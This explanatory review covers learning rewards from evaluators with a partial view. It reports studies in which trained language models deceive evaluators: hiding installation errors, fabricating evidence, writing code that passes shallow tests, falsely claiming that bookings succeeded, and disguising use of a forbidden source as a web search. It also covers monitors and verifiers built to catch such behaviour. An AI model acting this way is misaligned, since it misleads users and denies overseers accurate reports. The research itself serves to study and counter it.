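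If the evaluator sees everything, the kernel contains only zero and the theorem reduces to the earlier result for full observation. Otherwise, the ambiguity can matter much more than potential shaping, because it concerns the returns themselves and can change which policy is best.

In the backup example, each outcome is a separate trajectory, so every return function is realisable and the ambiguity is the whole kernel. Suppose that some episodes continue with a test that tries to restore the file. The test visibly fails if there is no backup, and a failure lowers the return by 1. When "done" is followed by a failed test, the evaluator knows that the agent skipped the backup and values the episode at −5. The evaluator values a refusal followed by a failed test at −1. The difference of −4 must be the difference between skipping and refusing, so y = −4, and the equation then gives x = 4.

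The kernel still contains the change that adds 1 and subtracts 3, but this change is no longer realisable. Lowering the reward for skipping by 3 would also lower the return of the episode in which the test exposes it. The evaluator's answers about that episode rule this out, so the ambiguity is zero. The argument works only if the evaluator's values are a sum over states, so that a missing backup is equally bad whether or not anyone discovers it.

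Random noise in the evaluator's view can be less harmful than a view in which two outcomes look identical. Lang and colleagues describe a case in which observations are noisy but each trajectory produces a distinct pattern of noise. If the evaluator reasons by Bayes' rule and rules nothing out in advance, the evaluator's choices then determine the return function, even when developers do not know what the evaluator saw each time.

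### The installation examples again

In the CUDA example, a dangerous ambiguity remains because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent discarded error messages. If the evaluator considers the two cases equally likely, developers could add 1 to the reward for a success with errors discarded and subtract 1 from the reward for a success with normal logging without changing any of the evaluator's answers. With an even chance of success and an extra penalty of 1 for a hidden failure, this change would swap the returns of the two policies, giving 3.5 for hiding errors and 3 for logging them.

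The NumPy example has no ambiguity. The evaluator is unsure only about the log that doesn't mention NumPy. From three other logs, the evaluator can tell that the agent did nothing, hit an error at the start, or hit an error after installing Python. Comparing the two errors gives the value of installing Python, which determines the value of stopping after that installation. The value of a quiet NumPy installation then follows from the evaluator's average, as x did in the backup example.

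Lang and colleagues tested the correction by building the belief matrix into the loss function of their small training runs. Again, all ten runs in each setting ended with the same policy.

| Setting | Best policy | Standard training | Training that models the evaluator's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% success, evaluator moderately suspicious | Log errors | Hide errors | Hide errors |
| CUDA, 10% success, evaluator very suspicious | Stop | Log errors | **Stop** |
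| NumPy, 50% success, evaluator trusting | Install quietly | Stop | **Install quietly** |
| NumPy, 50% success, evaluator sceptical | Install quietly | Install verbosely | **Install quietly** |

Modelling the evaluator's view found the best policy in three of the four settings, while standard training found it in none. The theorem predicts only the two NumPy successes. Lang and colleagues call the CUDA success luck, because the ambiguity is present there too. In the CUDA setting, stopping after the drivers is worth 1 and a hidden failure is worth −5. Both produce the same log, which the evaluator values at −4.4. Values of −3 for stopping and about −4.6 for a hidden failure give the same average, and one can choose the state rewards so that every other answer stays the same. Logging errors, worth −2.5, would then appear to be the best policy. The data fit both sets of values equally well,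 so the outcome depended on which solution the learning algorithm happened to reach.

The evaluator may not recognise a successful correction. In the CUDA setting with 10 per cent success, the evaluator would still rate the best policy below the one from standard training. The same happens in the NumPy setting with a sceptical evaluator, who underestimates the best policy by 2.25. Developers could not check the result against the ratings of the people whose values they were trying to learn, and would have to trust the mathematics instead.

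### When developers get the beliefs slightly wrong

Developers also have to learn the evaluator's beliefs, which they may not be able to infer from the comparisons alone. In the backup example with the restore test, "done" is worth 2 to an evaluator who gives the backup a probability of 0.75 and values it at 4, and also to one who gives it a probability of 0.5 and values it at 8. This resembles the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann found in separating a person's goals from their planning. Lang and colleagues add that beliefs differ from person to person, and that even a perfectly rational evaluator's beliefs depend on which policies they expected beforehand.

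Their Theorem 5.4 offers some reassurance. It requires the ambiguity to be zero. Suppose the developers' belief matrix differs from the true one by at most ρ, for a sufficiently small ρ, and they choose the return function whose predicted expectations come closest to the evaluator's actual ones. Then

$$\|\tilde G - G\| \le \rho \cdot \|G\| \cdot Q\Big(\big\|(r(\mathbf{B})^{T} r(\mathbf{B}))^{-1}\big\|,\; \|r(\mathbf{B})\|\Big)$$

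where r(**B**) is the belief matrix applied only to realisable returns and Q is a polynomial of degree 5. The error in the returns grows at most in proportion to the error in the beliefs, and this also limits how much true return the resulting policy can lose.

The factor Q may be large, however, because it grows when the belief matrix barely distinguishes two return functions. Suppose developers assume a probability of 0.80 in the backup example when the evaluator's true probability is 0.75. They solve 0.8x + 0.2 × (−4) = 2 and get x = 3.5 instead of 4. A very distrustful evaluator might give the backup a probability of 0.05, and so value "done" at −3.6. If developers assume 0.10, they solve 0.1x + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.6 and get x = 0 instead of 4, although their error about the belief is again 0.05.

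The theorem gives no guarantee when the ambiguity is not zero, as in the CUDA example. Lang and colleagues leave open how often the ambiguity is zero in realistic environments, and how a learner might pick a safe return function when it is not. They raise the possibility of a policy that acts conservatively given the remaining uncertainty.

### Features instead of full histories

Nobody could write down a belief matrix for an agent working on a real computer. Lang and Forré's feature model does not need one. It defines the return as a weighted sum of the actual strengths of a trajectory's features. The evaluator's judgement uses the same weights, but applies them to the strengths that the evaluator believes the features have.

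Suppose an evaluator cares about correctness and style, with weights of 3 and 2, but usually assumes that a well-written answer is also correct. They value an answer at 5 if they believe it has a strength of 1 on both features, and at 10 if they believe it has a strength of 2 on both. From these judgements, developers can infer that the weights add up to 5, but not what each weight is. If the evaluator also gives a value of 2 to a polished answer that they can tell is wrong, with a strength of 1 on style and 0 on correctness, developers can infer that the weight on style is 2 and the weight on correctness is 3. They could then give a polished wrong answer a score of 2 even if the evaluator had believed it was correct and valued it at 5.

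Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when no ambiguity remains. They prove that a model is complete if the evaluator's beliefs vary enough to span all the combinations of features possible in the environment. The evaluator can be wrong about many individual cases, as long as developers know what the evaluator believed. Developers can also collect judgements of simulated situations to learn about combinations that the evaluator would otherwise never believe they had seen. But to correct for the evaluator's errors, developers must know which features each trajectory really has as well as which ones the evaluator believes it has, so knowing how much the evaluator values correctness does not help if nobody can tell whether an answer is correct.

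Developers do not have a list of the evaluator's features either. Lang and Forré relax this requirement with the idea of covering. One belief model covers another if it can represent every combination of return function and feedback that is compatible with the other. If a model is complete and covers the true one, developers can use it instead to infer returns. In the example, a model could use correctness as one feature and the sum of correctness and style as the other. Weights of 1 and 2 on these features give the same scores as weights of 3 and 2 on the originals. More generally, Lang and Forré prove that a model covers the evaluator's exactly when there is a linear translation from its features to the evaluator's that also agrees with the evaluator's beliefs about observations.

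Lang and Forré see foundation models, the large pre-trained networks behind current AI systems, as a possible source of such features, and propose adapting these models to build a belief model that covers the evaluator's. Researchers already use a tool called a sparse autoencoder to map a language model's internal activity linearly onto features that people can interpret. A larger set of features is more likely to cover the true ones, but it also has more weights to determine, so the evaluator's beliefs have to vary in more ways before the model is complete. Lang and Forré prove results about belief models and work through toy examples, but they do not build such a model from a network, and they describe the proposal as preliminary.

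### When the learning system has a partial view

So far the learning system has had access to the full state, and only the evaluator has lacked information. But an assistant often can't see its user's goals or level of understanding. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies how to learn a reward when part of the state is hidden from the learning system.

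They argue that a reward model without memory has the wrong form for the task. Suppose two conversations both end with the user writing "thanks". Given everything said earlier, the probability that the user has understood is 0.75 in the first conversation and 0.25 in the second. If ending the conversation is worth 1 when the user has understood and −1 otherwise, the expected reward for ending it is 0.5 in the first and −0.5 in the second. A model that scores only the latest message has to give both the same score, however much data it is trained on. A reward model that reads the whole conversation can avoid this particular problem, at least in principle.

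Zolnouri and Cayci replace the latest observation with a belief, which gives the probability of each hidden state given the history so far. A Bayesian filter updates the belief in two stages, first for how the state may have changed and then for the new observation. Suppose there is a 0.5 probability that the user understands. After an explanation, 90 per cent of users who already understood still do, and 30 per cent of those who didn't now do, so the probability rises to 0.6. The user then writes "thanks", which 80 per cent of users who understand would write, compared with 40 per cent of those who don't. Bayes' rule raises the probability to 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.16) = 0.75. The reward model averages its features over the belief, sums these averages along each trajectory, and learns from comparisons between trajectories using the Bradley-Terry rule.

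The filter needs a model of how hidden states change and what observations they produce. Developers have to estimate that model, and its errors enter at every update. To bound their effect, Zolnouri and Cayci make several assumptions:

- There are finitely many hidden states, observations and actions, and the true probabilities have a particular exponential (log-linear) form.
- The estimated model is already close to the true one.
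- The reward is a weighted sum of known features.
- Evaluators answer by the Bradley-Terry rule, using the exact beliefs that the true model would give.
- The environment and its observations together satisfy a mixing condition, which stops errors from building up.

The mixing condition is α = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1. Here κ_P is the smallest overlap between the next-state probabilities of any two hidden states, and κ_Φ is the smallest overlap between their observation probabilities. A value of 1 means complete overlap and 0 means none. When the condition holds, the expected error in the beliefs stays below 1/(1 − α) times a bound on the error added at each step. In a four-state example from the paper, α is 0.88, so 1/(1 − α) is about 8.

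This condition is demanding. With κ_P = 0.5, the observations from different states must overlap by more than two thirds. If a broken driver stays broken and a working one stays working, the two have no next state in common, so κ_P is zero and the condition fails whatever the observations are. The theorem therefore doesn't cover lasting hidden failures. Zolnouri and Cayci acknowledge that the condition may be too strict for nearly deterministic environments and don't claim it is necessary.

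Their main result bounds the error in the learned reward weights by three terms:

$$\text{error} \;\lesssim\; \tilde O\!\left(\frac{\sqrt d}{\rho \sqrt N}\right) + O\!\left(\frac{T B_r\, \varepsilon_b}{\sqrt \zeta}\right) + O\!\left(r_\mu \sqrt \zeta\right)$$

N is the number of comparisons, d the number of reward features, T the length of a trajectory and ε_b the bound on the average error in the beliefs. B_r and r_μ limit the size of the features and weights, ζ is a constant that keeps the estimate stable, and ρ measures how informative the answers are (unrelated to the ρ in Theorem 5.4). More comparisons reduce only the first term. With the recommended ζ, the other two shrink with the square root of the belief error, so cutting that error to a quarter halves them.

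The full bound loosens quickly as trajectories get longer, because 1/ρ grows exponentially with their length. In the paper's experiment, which uses ten steps, 1/ρ is about 9.5, but with 100 steps and the same feature and weight limits it would be about 485 million. The bound would then be almost uninformative for an agent's long task, although the actual error might be far smaller than it allows.

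Zolnouri and Cayci tested the parts of this procedure separately on synthetic data. In environments with 20 hidden states, the filter's error rose and then levelled off, and was larger for larger α. They also estimated the environment model from 80,000 trajectories, in five environments chosen to meet the theorem's conditions. After 20 iterations, the typical error had fallen to about 42 per cent of its starting value. For reward learning, they used between 10 and 50,000 comparisons and set the belief error by hand, at levels from 0.05 to 0.30. More comparisons reduced the error in the weights, while larger belief errors generally increased it. This last experiment ran no filter, so the study does not show how the whole procedure performs when the beliefs come from an estimated model. None of the experiments involved people or language models.

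The assumption about evaluators also limits how far the result applies to deceptive behaviour. Evaluators in this model may not know the hidden state, but they draw perfect conclusions from the history, so they never form the false beliefs that lead standard training to reward a hidden error.

### Hidden states in the evaluator

The evaluator can also have a hidden state. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti and colleagues, 2024) studies the case where the environment is fully visible but the evaluator's mood or confidence is hidden. For example, a reader may start out amused by a text and become frustrated halfway through. This internal state can depend on everything that has happened so far, and it affects the reward for what comes next.

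Treating each possible history as a separate state would handle this, but the number of histories grows exponentially with the episode's length. In theoretical work, Kausik and colleagues give algorithms whose guarantees avoid that growth in the part of the bound that depends on the environment's states and actions. Their framework also allows feedback during an episode, and they illustrate the value of this with a combination lock that clicks as long as every digit so far is correct. A lock with six digits and ten options for each has a million combinations, but someone who can always hear the clicks needs at most 60 tries.

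In this framework, the evaluator's satisfaction is the reward, so a policy that gets better ratings by first putting the evaluator in a good mood has, by definition, done better. For Lang and colleagues, the evaluator's values concern what happened in the environment, and a mistaken impression of it is an error that training should correct. Developers have to decide which kind of hidden state they are dealing with before they model it, because the comparisons may look the same in both cases.

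### Paying for a fuller view, or asking the model

Developers might avoid modelling evaluators' beliefs in such detail by giving evaluators more information. Showing them every trajectory in full may cost too much, so Lang and colleagues suggest mixing a few expensive judgements based on a full view with many cheap ones based on a partial view. They cite Mallen and Belrose (2024) on balancing the quantity and quality of labels.

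The expensive labels can help resolve this ambiguity. In the original backup example, without the restore test, suppose some evaluators can inspect the backup drive. When they compare a confirmed backup with a refusal, developers learn that x = 4. The answers from evaluators who can't inspect the drive then give y = −4, if developers assume the belief of 0.75. If the evaluators who can inspect the drive also compare a confirmed skip with a refusal, developers can calculate that belief from the value the other evaluators place on "done" instead of guessing it.

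This works only if developers keep track of which answers came from which view, because standard training would treat them all as the same kind of judgement. The inspections also have to cover the right cases. Each new kind of full-view comparison removes at most one independent direction of ambiguity, and a complex environment may have many. When consequences appear only months later, a full view may be impossible to get by the time the labels are due.

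The trained model may already have the information the evaluator lacks, since it either made the backup or skipped it. Lang and colleagues suggest letting the evaluator ask the model about the facts that matter, which would bring training closer to the fully observed case. This is similar to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which Christiano and colleagues set out in 2021, of getting a model to report what it knows when nobody can check the answer. If the model says "yes, I made the backup" whether or not it did, the evaluator learns nothing. Training on the evaluator's approval could encourage that answer, because it looks better than admitting it skipped the backup.

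Asking the model would remove the need to specify the evaluator's beliefs, but developers would then have to understand the model's beliefs and translate its internal concepts into human ones. In 2024, Lang and colleagues described this as an unsolved problem. Mixed labelling is safer where inspection is possible, because each full-view label is based on something the evaluator can see. Where inspection isn't possible, developers would need other evidence that the model's answers are true.

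## Studies of people and language models judging on incomplete information

The proofs assume an evaluator with fixed beliefs and a policy that finds whatever looks best to that evaluator. Real evaluators run short of time, and a language model may never find the behaviour that would fool them. Researchers have therefore trained language models on judgements based on incomplete information, using tasks where the researchers know the right answer, and compared what evaluators approved with what was correct.

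### Wrong answers that people accept

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge the work of language models before and after RLHF. In one task, the model answered questions about passages averaging 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). It had to choose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and argue for its choice. In the other task, it wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all the benchmark's tests for it, 34 on average.

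The researchers designed the rewards to imitate human judgement. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's evaluations of such answers and arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare the replies of two models. They had too little human data on programs to train a reward model, so they first watched how people checked programs. These evaluators wrote 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. This rule agreed with human verdicts (correlation 0.59) almost as well as people agreed with each other (0.63).

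For the final evaluation, 35 people hired through the freelance site Upwork had three minutes per question and could see the passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. They earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether each answer or program came from the model before or after RLHF.

| | Questions, general reward model | Questions, task-specific reward model | Programs |
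|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Wrong verdicts, before and after RLHF | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong work accepted, before and after RLHF | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators ended up less accurate than a coin toss. They put in at least as much effort as before, using the full three minutes per question both times and spending slightly longer on the later programs.

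The starting model's incorrect programs typically failed the first of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, whereas the trained model's could pass them all. The trained model's incorrect programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. On the questions, both versions made up evidence, but the trained one did it more convincingly, for example by inventing statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the model became more accurate and misled people far less often, so the problem lay in the reward rather than in reinforcement learning itself.

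They also tried to spot incorrect programs from the network's internal activity, but did little better than guessing. A similar method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had trained to write faulty code. This result covers only one method, but it is discouraging for anyone who hopes to learn from the model what the evaluator cannot see.

### Out of sight or out of time

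These evaluators could technically see everything they needed, but a 5,000-token passage takes perhaps 15 minutes to read, and ten minutes is only enough for a few tests of a program. Unlike someone judging a backup they cannot inspect, they would have benefited from more time or skill.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) examined the code and found a stricter limit on the reward models for the questions, which received the question, the two answers and the argument, but never the passage. They could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The policy had little more information, because the program cut the passages to about a tenth of their average length. GPT-4o judged that 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer. In the paper's reruns,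 the policy ended up giving the same letter about 98 per cent of the time.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model. They gave both networks the full passage, switched to a newer language model that could read longer texts, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, but had stayed at about 50 per cent in the original study.

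They attribute the original failure entirely to the missing passage, but their control run doesn't quite support this. When they removed the passage again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The newer model or the new prompts were evidently enough to stop the decline. Restoring the passage increased learning from very little to a lot.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say that shortening texts is common in reinforcement learning software, and that they withheld the passage on purpose because people with limited time cannot check long documents either. The critics object that the original paper did not mention this choice.

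The study is therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF produces misleading answers, and better evidence of what happens when the judge cannot check them. The policy learned to satisfy a reward model that could not see the passage, and the same arguments then persuaded people who had the passage but no time to read it.

The programming result has held up better so far. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited answers to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect, but they did not rerun the programming task, the task-specific reward model or the human evaluation.

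### When users give the feedback

Developers can also train on reactions from the people who use a system, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. This costs them nothing, but users have even less reason than paid evaluators to check what they are told. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied the effects with simulated users. (Carroll is also one of the critics of the study by Wen and colleagues.)

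They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to users played by another language model, received a positive or negative rating, and trained on the conversations with the clearest ratings. The conversations covered four situations:

- **Booking:** The assistant tries to book a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see.
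- **Therapy:** The user wants support for a harmful habit such as drug use.
- **Advice:** The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, and rates the assistant after deciding.
- **Politics:** The user asks a question that reveals their opinion.

The booking task most closely resembles the hidden installation error in the proofs. Simulated users tended to rate the assistant badly when it mentioned the booking error. It learned instead to claim that the booking had succeeded, to ask for more details as if nothing had gone wrong, or to raise doubts about the trip. The false claim is deceptive inflation, because it could earn a good rating from users who couldn't see the failed call.

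In the other three situations, the harmful behaviour was visible in the conversation. The therapy user could read the assistant's encouragement to take drugs, and approved of it. Showing such a user more of what the assistant did would not help, because the user rewards the harmful behaviour even when they can see it.

Williams and colleagues also tested a version of the therapy task in which only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful encouragement. A model that encouraged everyone would have lost the approval of the other 98 per cent, so a model could get the highest average rating only by telling the two groups apart. The trained model used background details about each user to do this, and still gave the large majority appropriate advice. An average over all users would therefore hardly have revealed the problem. Public tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity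 also showed no difference between the trained model and the original.

The researchers tried two safeguards. First, they mixed ordinary safety data into the training, up to 75 per cent of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved scores on the public tests. Second, they had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training, using four versions of the filter, including one with a written set of principles and one with a five-point scale of harm. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the booking task, it stopped the assistant from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead. A judge would find this harder to recognise as misconduct because the same words might be honest advice.

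The simulated users are the main weakness of this work. The researchers wrote the instructions that determined what these users would reward, and they call the advice scenario unrealistic. The 2 per cent figure was an experimental setting, not an estimate of how many real people would respond this way. The results do show that a small group can be enough, if it exists and the model can identify it. But a model usually has no information about the paid evaluator who will judge it, so it must rely on what works on evaluators in general.

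Real preference data also favour agreement to some extent. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis of Anthropic's data in which agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. It also describes conflicting evidence about when in training sycophancy begins. One study found it in models that had not yet had any preference training, but the result did not replicate on OpenAI's models. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites work by Bo and colleagues in which a sycophantic assistant could keep users from correcting their misconceptions in a technical task.

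Chandna and colleagues criticise the earlier study but accept that training on user feedback has led deployed systems to mislead people. They doubt that standard training with paid evaluators has the same effect.

### Judging after the outcome

Someone who has just received confident advice about a television can rate the conversation, but does not yet know how good the television is. *RLHS* tests whether it helps to ask for the rating after the evaluator has seen what the advice led to. Waiting for real outcomes would be slow and might expose people to harm, so a language model simulates the outcomes.

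In the main experiment, a chatbot helps a customer choose among three products. The chatbot can see a table of the products' features, while the customer has to ask about them. The customer has one requirement, such as 8K resolution, and may buy one product or none. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that doesn't meet the requirement scores −1. Otherwise the score is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. If the cheapest 8K television costs $600 and the customer pays $800 for another one, the score is 0.75.

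A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and compared pairs of conversations, producing 10,000 training comparisons for each task. In standard training, it gave its preference as soon as the conversation ended. In the hindsight version, it first made its purchase and learned how well the product matched what it wanted. When the chatbot was trained on immediate preferences, satisfaction rose but the true score fell below zero, and the chatbot began to claim features that the products did not have. Satisfaction and the true score both rose when it was trained on hindsight preferences.

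The researchers then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people recruited online, split evenly between the two versions. Participants rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement, and buyers could then return the product.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
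| True score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows why ordinary feedback fails here. People liked the two chatbots about equally before they knew the outcome, and their ratings of the one trained on immediate ratings did not correlate significantly with how well they had done.

Hindsight works because the chatbot can raise a customer's expectations of a television but cannot change its resolution. The researchers argue that this holds even if the simulation is inaccurate, as long as its errors do not depend on what the chatbot said. An inaccurate simulation can still train the chatbot to give bad advice. If the simulation wrongly predicts that customers will be happy with a cheap television, the chatbot will learn to recommend that model, even though it has no reason to oversell it.

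A shop with a table of features is also a favourable case. The outcome is immediate and depends on one fact, and participants chose from a few set questions and read prewritten replies. The researchers acknowledge that a simple simulation may miss how causes and effects unfold in longer, multi-stage situations. Leike and colleagues thought people could not judge a proposed change to an ecosystem unaided, and predicting its outcome may be as hard as judging the proposal. Every judgement used for training came from a language model, and the human participants tested the finished chatbots.

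### Helping the evaluator

In recursive reward modelling, trained agents help the evaluator judge another agent's work. Leike and colleagues give the example of an agent that designs computer chips. A person cannot tell from a blueprint whether a chip is good, but other agents can simulate its speed, estimate its heat output and lifetime, and search for security flaws. The evaluator uses their reports to compare designs, and these comparisons train the designer's reward model. Developers also train each helper by reward modelling, on a narrower task that should be easier to judge. If that task is still too hard to judge, the helper's evaluators can use helpers too.

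Leike and colleagues left open whether errors would accumulate along such a chain. If each level passed on 90 per cent of the flaws that reached it, about 66 per cent would reach the evaluator after four levels (0.9⁴). The loss would be smaller if helpers caught one another's mistakes, and larger if the agent under evaluation learned which flaws the helpers tend to miss, much as the programs in Wen and colleagues' study came to pass the tests that people usually write.

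Researchers have tried to help evaluators in several ways, including breaking a task into parts, generating test cases, and having models criticise an answer or debate it. Khan and colleagues (2024) also used questions about long passages and judges who could not read the whole text, but their judges could follow a debate between models and use a tool that confirmed whether a quotation was genuine. They reported more truthful answers when the debaters were more persuasive. The reward models that Chandna and colleagues criticised had the same gap in information but none of this help. Wen and colleagues note that most research on assistance has not measured how well it works against subtle, misleading errors, the kind that matters most here.

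Li and colleagues put a helper under that kind of pressure in 2026. In their method, an agent earns its usual reward for a result that looks good. A second language model, the monitor, reads the complete record of what the agent did and either accuses it of deception or reports none. Each accusation has to name the behaviour, quote the evidence and explain the connection. A program checks that the quotations really occur in the record, and a third model, the verifier, decides whether they support the accusation. The agent's payoff is

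$$R_{\text{obs}} - \lambda V$$

where R_obs is the reward for what the evaluator sees, V is the verifier's score for the accusation, limited to between 0 and 1 when it serves as a penalty, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose that cheating earns 1, honest work earns 0.4, and λ is 1.5. If the monitor proves three quarters of all cheating, cheating is worth 1 − 1.5 × 0.75 = −0.125 on average, and honesty pays better.

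The monitor learns during training, and faster than the agent, because the agent could search for wording that gets past a fixed monitor. Li and colleagues prove that the agent is honest in equilibrium if the verifier is perfect and the penalty outweighs the gain from deception. An imperfect verifier can also be enough. The ideal verifier gives the monitor c for correctly exposing deception, 0 for correctly reporting none, and −c for anything else. If the real verifier's average scores are always within c/2 of these, a correct report still scores higher than an incorrect one. The penalty must also be large enough to outweigh the gain from deception despite these errors.

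In one experiment, agents answered factual questions by searching, but could also use a forbidden source that contained the answers. The table gives the share of questions on which they used that source, followed by the share they answered correctly without it.

| Agent | Ordinary training | Fixed monitor | Monitor that learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.7% / 0.0% | 48.0% / 21.3% | 0.0% / 38.2% |
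| Qwen3-4B | 99.9% / 0.0% | 97.3% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 46.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100.0% / 0.0% | 24.8% / 37.6% | 0.0% / 47.4% |

Before this training, the same agents used the forbidden source on less than 1 per cent of questions. After ordinary training, they used it almost every time, and in 5 to 15 per cent of cases they presented the result as a normal web search. Training agents to report on their own reasoning also kept them from using the source, but they then answered at most 27 per cent of the questions correctly.

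The results varied more in a role-playing task, in which a user asked the agent about a mistake it had made or a hidden motive it had. In Li and colleagues' figures, ordinary training reduced Qwen3-8B's deception from 69 to 31 per cent, although they write that it pushed deception to nearly 100 per cent in all tasks. With a monitor that learned, deception was between 6 and 9 per cent for all three agents. These last figures depend on another language model's judgements of what counts as deception, which matched human labels in 93.3 per cent of 480 cases.

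Much of the benefit depended on the verifier looking up quotations and reasoning in writing. It approved about half of the false accusations in the question-answering task when it lacked the program that looked up quotations, and rejected 87 per cent of the true ones when it didn't write out its reasoning. The complete version, using Qwen3-8B, wrongly approved 1.9 per cent and wrongly rejected 8.8 per cent.

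The method helps when a full record exists and nobody has the time or skill to read it. It cannot uncover events that the record omits or later consequences. Using the forbidden source was also easy to define as cheating, but slanted summaries and overconfident recommendations seldom are. No people took part in the training, so the experiment does not show how much a monitor's report would improve a person's judgement.

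With more training, a smaller monitor, Qwen2.5-3B, supervised the Qwen3-8B agent about as well as a larger monitor did. This supports the hope that an evaluator with the right help can oversee a more capable system. But Li and colleagues did not use the trained agent to monitor a stronger one, so they did not test whether errors accumulate from one generation to the next.

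## Measurements of how well reward models know their own uncertainty

Better-informed evaluators improve the judgements a reward model learns from, but developers still have to decide how far to trust each score. A forecaster who gives a 70 per cent chance of rain can check how often it rained after such forecasts. Nobody can check a reward model's score of 6 plus or minus 1 this way, because the true reward is never observed and evaluators reveal only which of two answers they prefer.

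### What comparisons leave open

The spread of raw scores across reward models can overstate their disagreement, because the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two answers' scores to predict which will be preferred. Suppose three reward models score one answer at 1, 6 and 11 and another at 0, 5 and 10. All three give the first answer a 73.1 per cent chance of winning, even though their scores for each answer have a standard deviation of 5.

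*RewardUQ* deals with this free constant by adding a term to the training loss of each ensemble member:

$$\frac{\gamma}{n} \sum_{(x, y^+, y^-)} \big(r(x, y^+) + r(x, y^-)\big)^2$$

Here y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ the rejected one, n the number of comparisons and γ the strength of the term. The term penalises any pair whose scores do not add up to zero. In the example, it pulls all three models towards scores of 0.5 and −0.5, where the standard deviation is zero. The researchers consider this step crucial and say developers often overlook it. Christiano and colleagues had handled the same problem by normalising each model's output before averaging.

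The scale of the scores is also hard to interpret. If an evaluator picks the better answer 73.1 per cent of the time, the gap in reward may be 1, or it may be 2 with an evaluator who is twice as noisy. An uncertainty of 1 therefore means little without knowing how far apart the scores usually are. In an example from *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a score of 0 with a standard deviation of 1 is hard to distinguish from neighbouring scores of −1 and 1, but the same score with a standard deviation of 10 is easy to distinguish from neighbours at −10,000 and 10,000.

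A further difficulty is separating lack of knowledge from noise in the judgements. For an ensemble, a standard formula splits the variance of the predicted choice Y into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}[Y] = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta\big[p_\theta\big]}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[p_\theta(1 - p_\theta)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

where p_θ is one member's predicted probability that the first answer wins.

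| Predictions of three members | Total variance | Epistemic part | Aleatoric part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.107 | 0.143 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |

The split depends on where we assume the noise comes from. Under the usual Bradley-Terry assumption, each answer has one fixed reward and all the randomness lies in the evaluator's choice, so any uncertainty about the reward is epistemic. In other models, the reward varies too, for instance from person to person.

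If all the labels contain the same error, such as approval of the robot hand's false grasp, both parts may still be small, as in the last row.

### How the estimators work

Most methods produce a score r and an uncertainty u for each answer and report the interval r ± k·u, where the developers choose the multiplier k.

The most direct way to estimate uncertainty is to train a full ensemble of separate reward models, as in the 2017 experiments. Models that fit the training data equally well may still disagree about unfamiliar answers. The mean of their scores is r and the standard deviation is u, so scores of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.5 give r = 1.1 and u = 0.36. With large language models, this takes a lot of compute and memory because each model must be trained and stored separately.

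Ensembles need less computation when their members share most of the network. A shared language model turns the prompt and answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and each member has its own small network, called a head, that turns the embedding into a score. *RewardUQ* uses 20 heads, each with two layers of 128 units, and a penalty keeps each head close to its own random starting point so that the heads remain different. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, used three heads of a single linear layer each and trained the shared network along with them. They took the lowest of the three scores as the reward. In their calibration test, this made the model underconfident at high levels of certainty, where it was right more often than it predicted.

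Ensemble members can also differ in the layers before the head. Low-rank adapters are small sets of weights added to a language model's layers and trained while the original weights stay fixed. *RewardUQ* trains eight sets, each with its own linear head. Each set changes the embedding, so ensemble members can differ in which features of an answer they emphasize, whereas heads on a frozen network all receive the same embedding.

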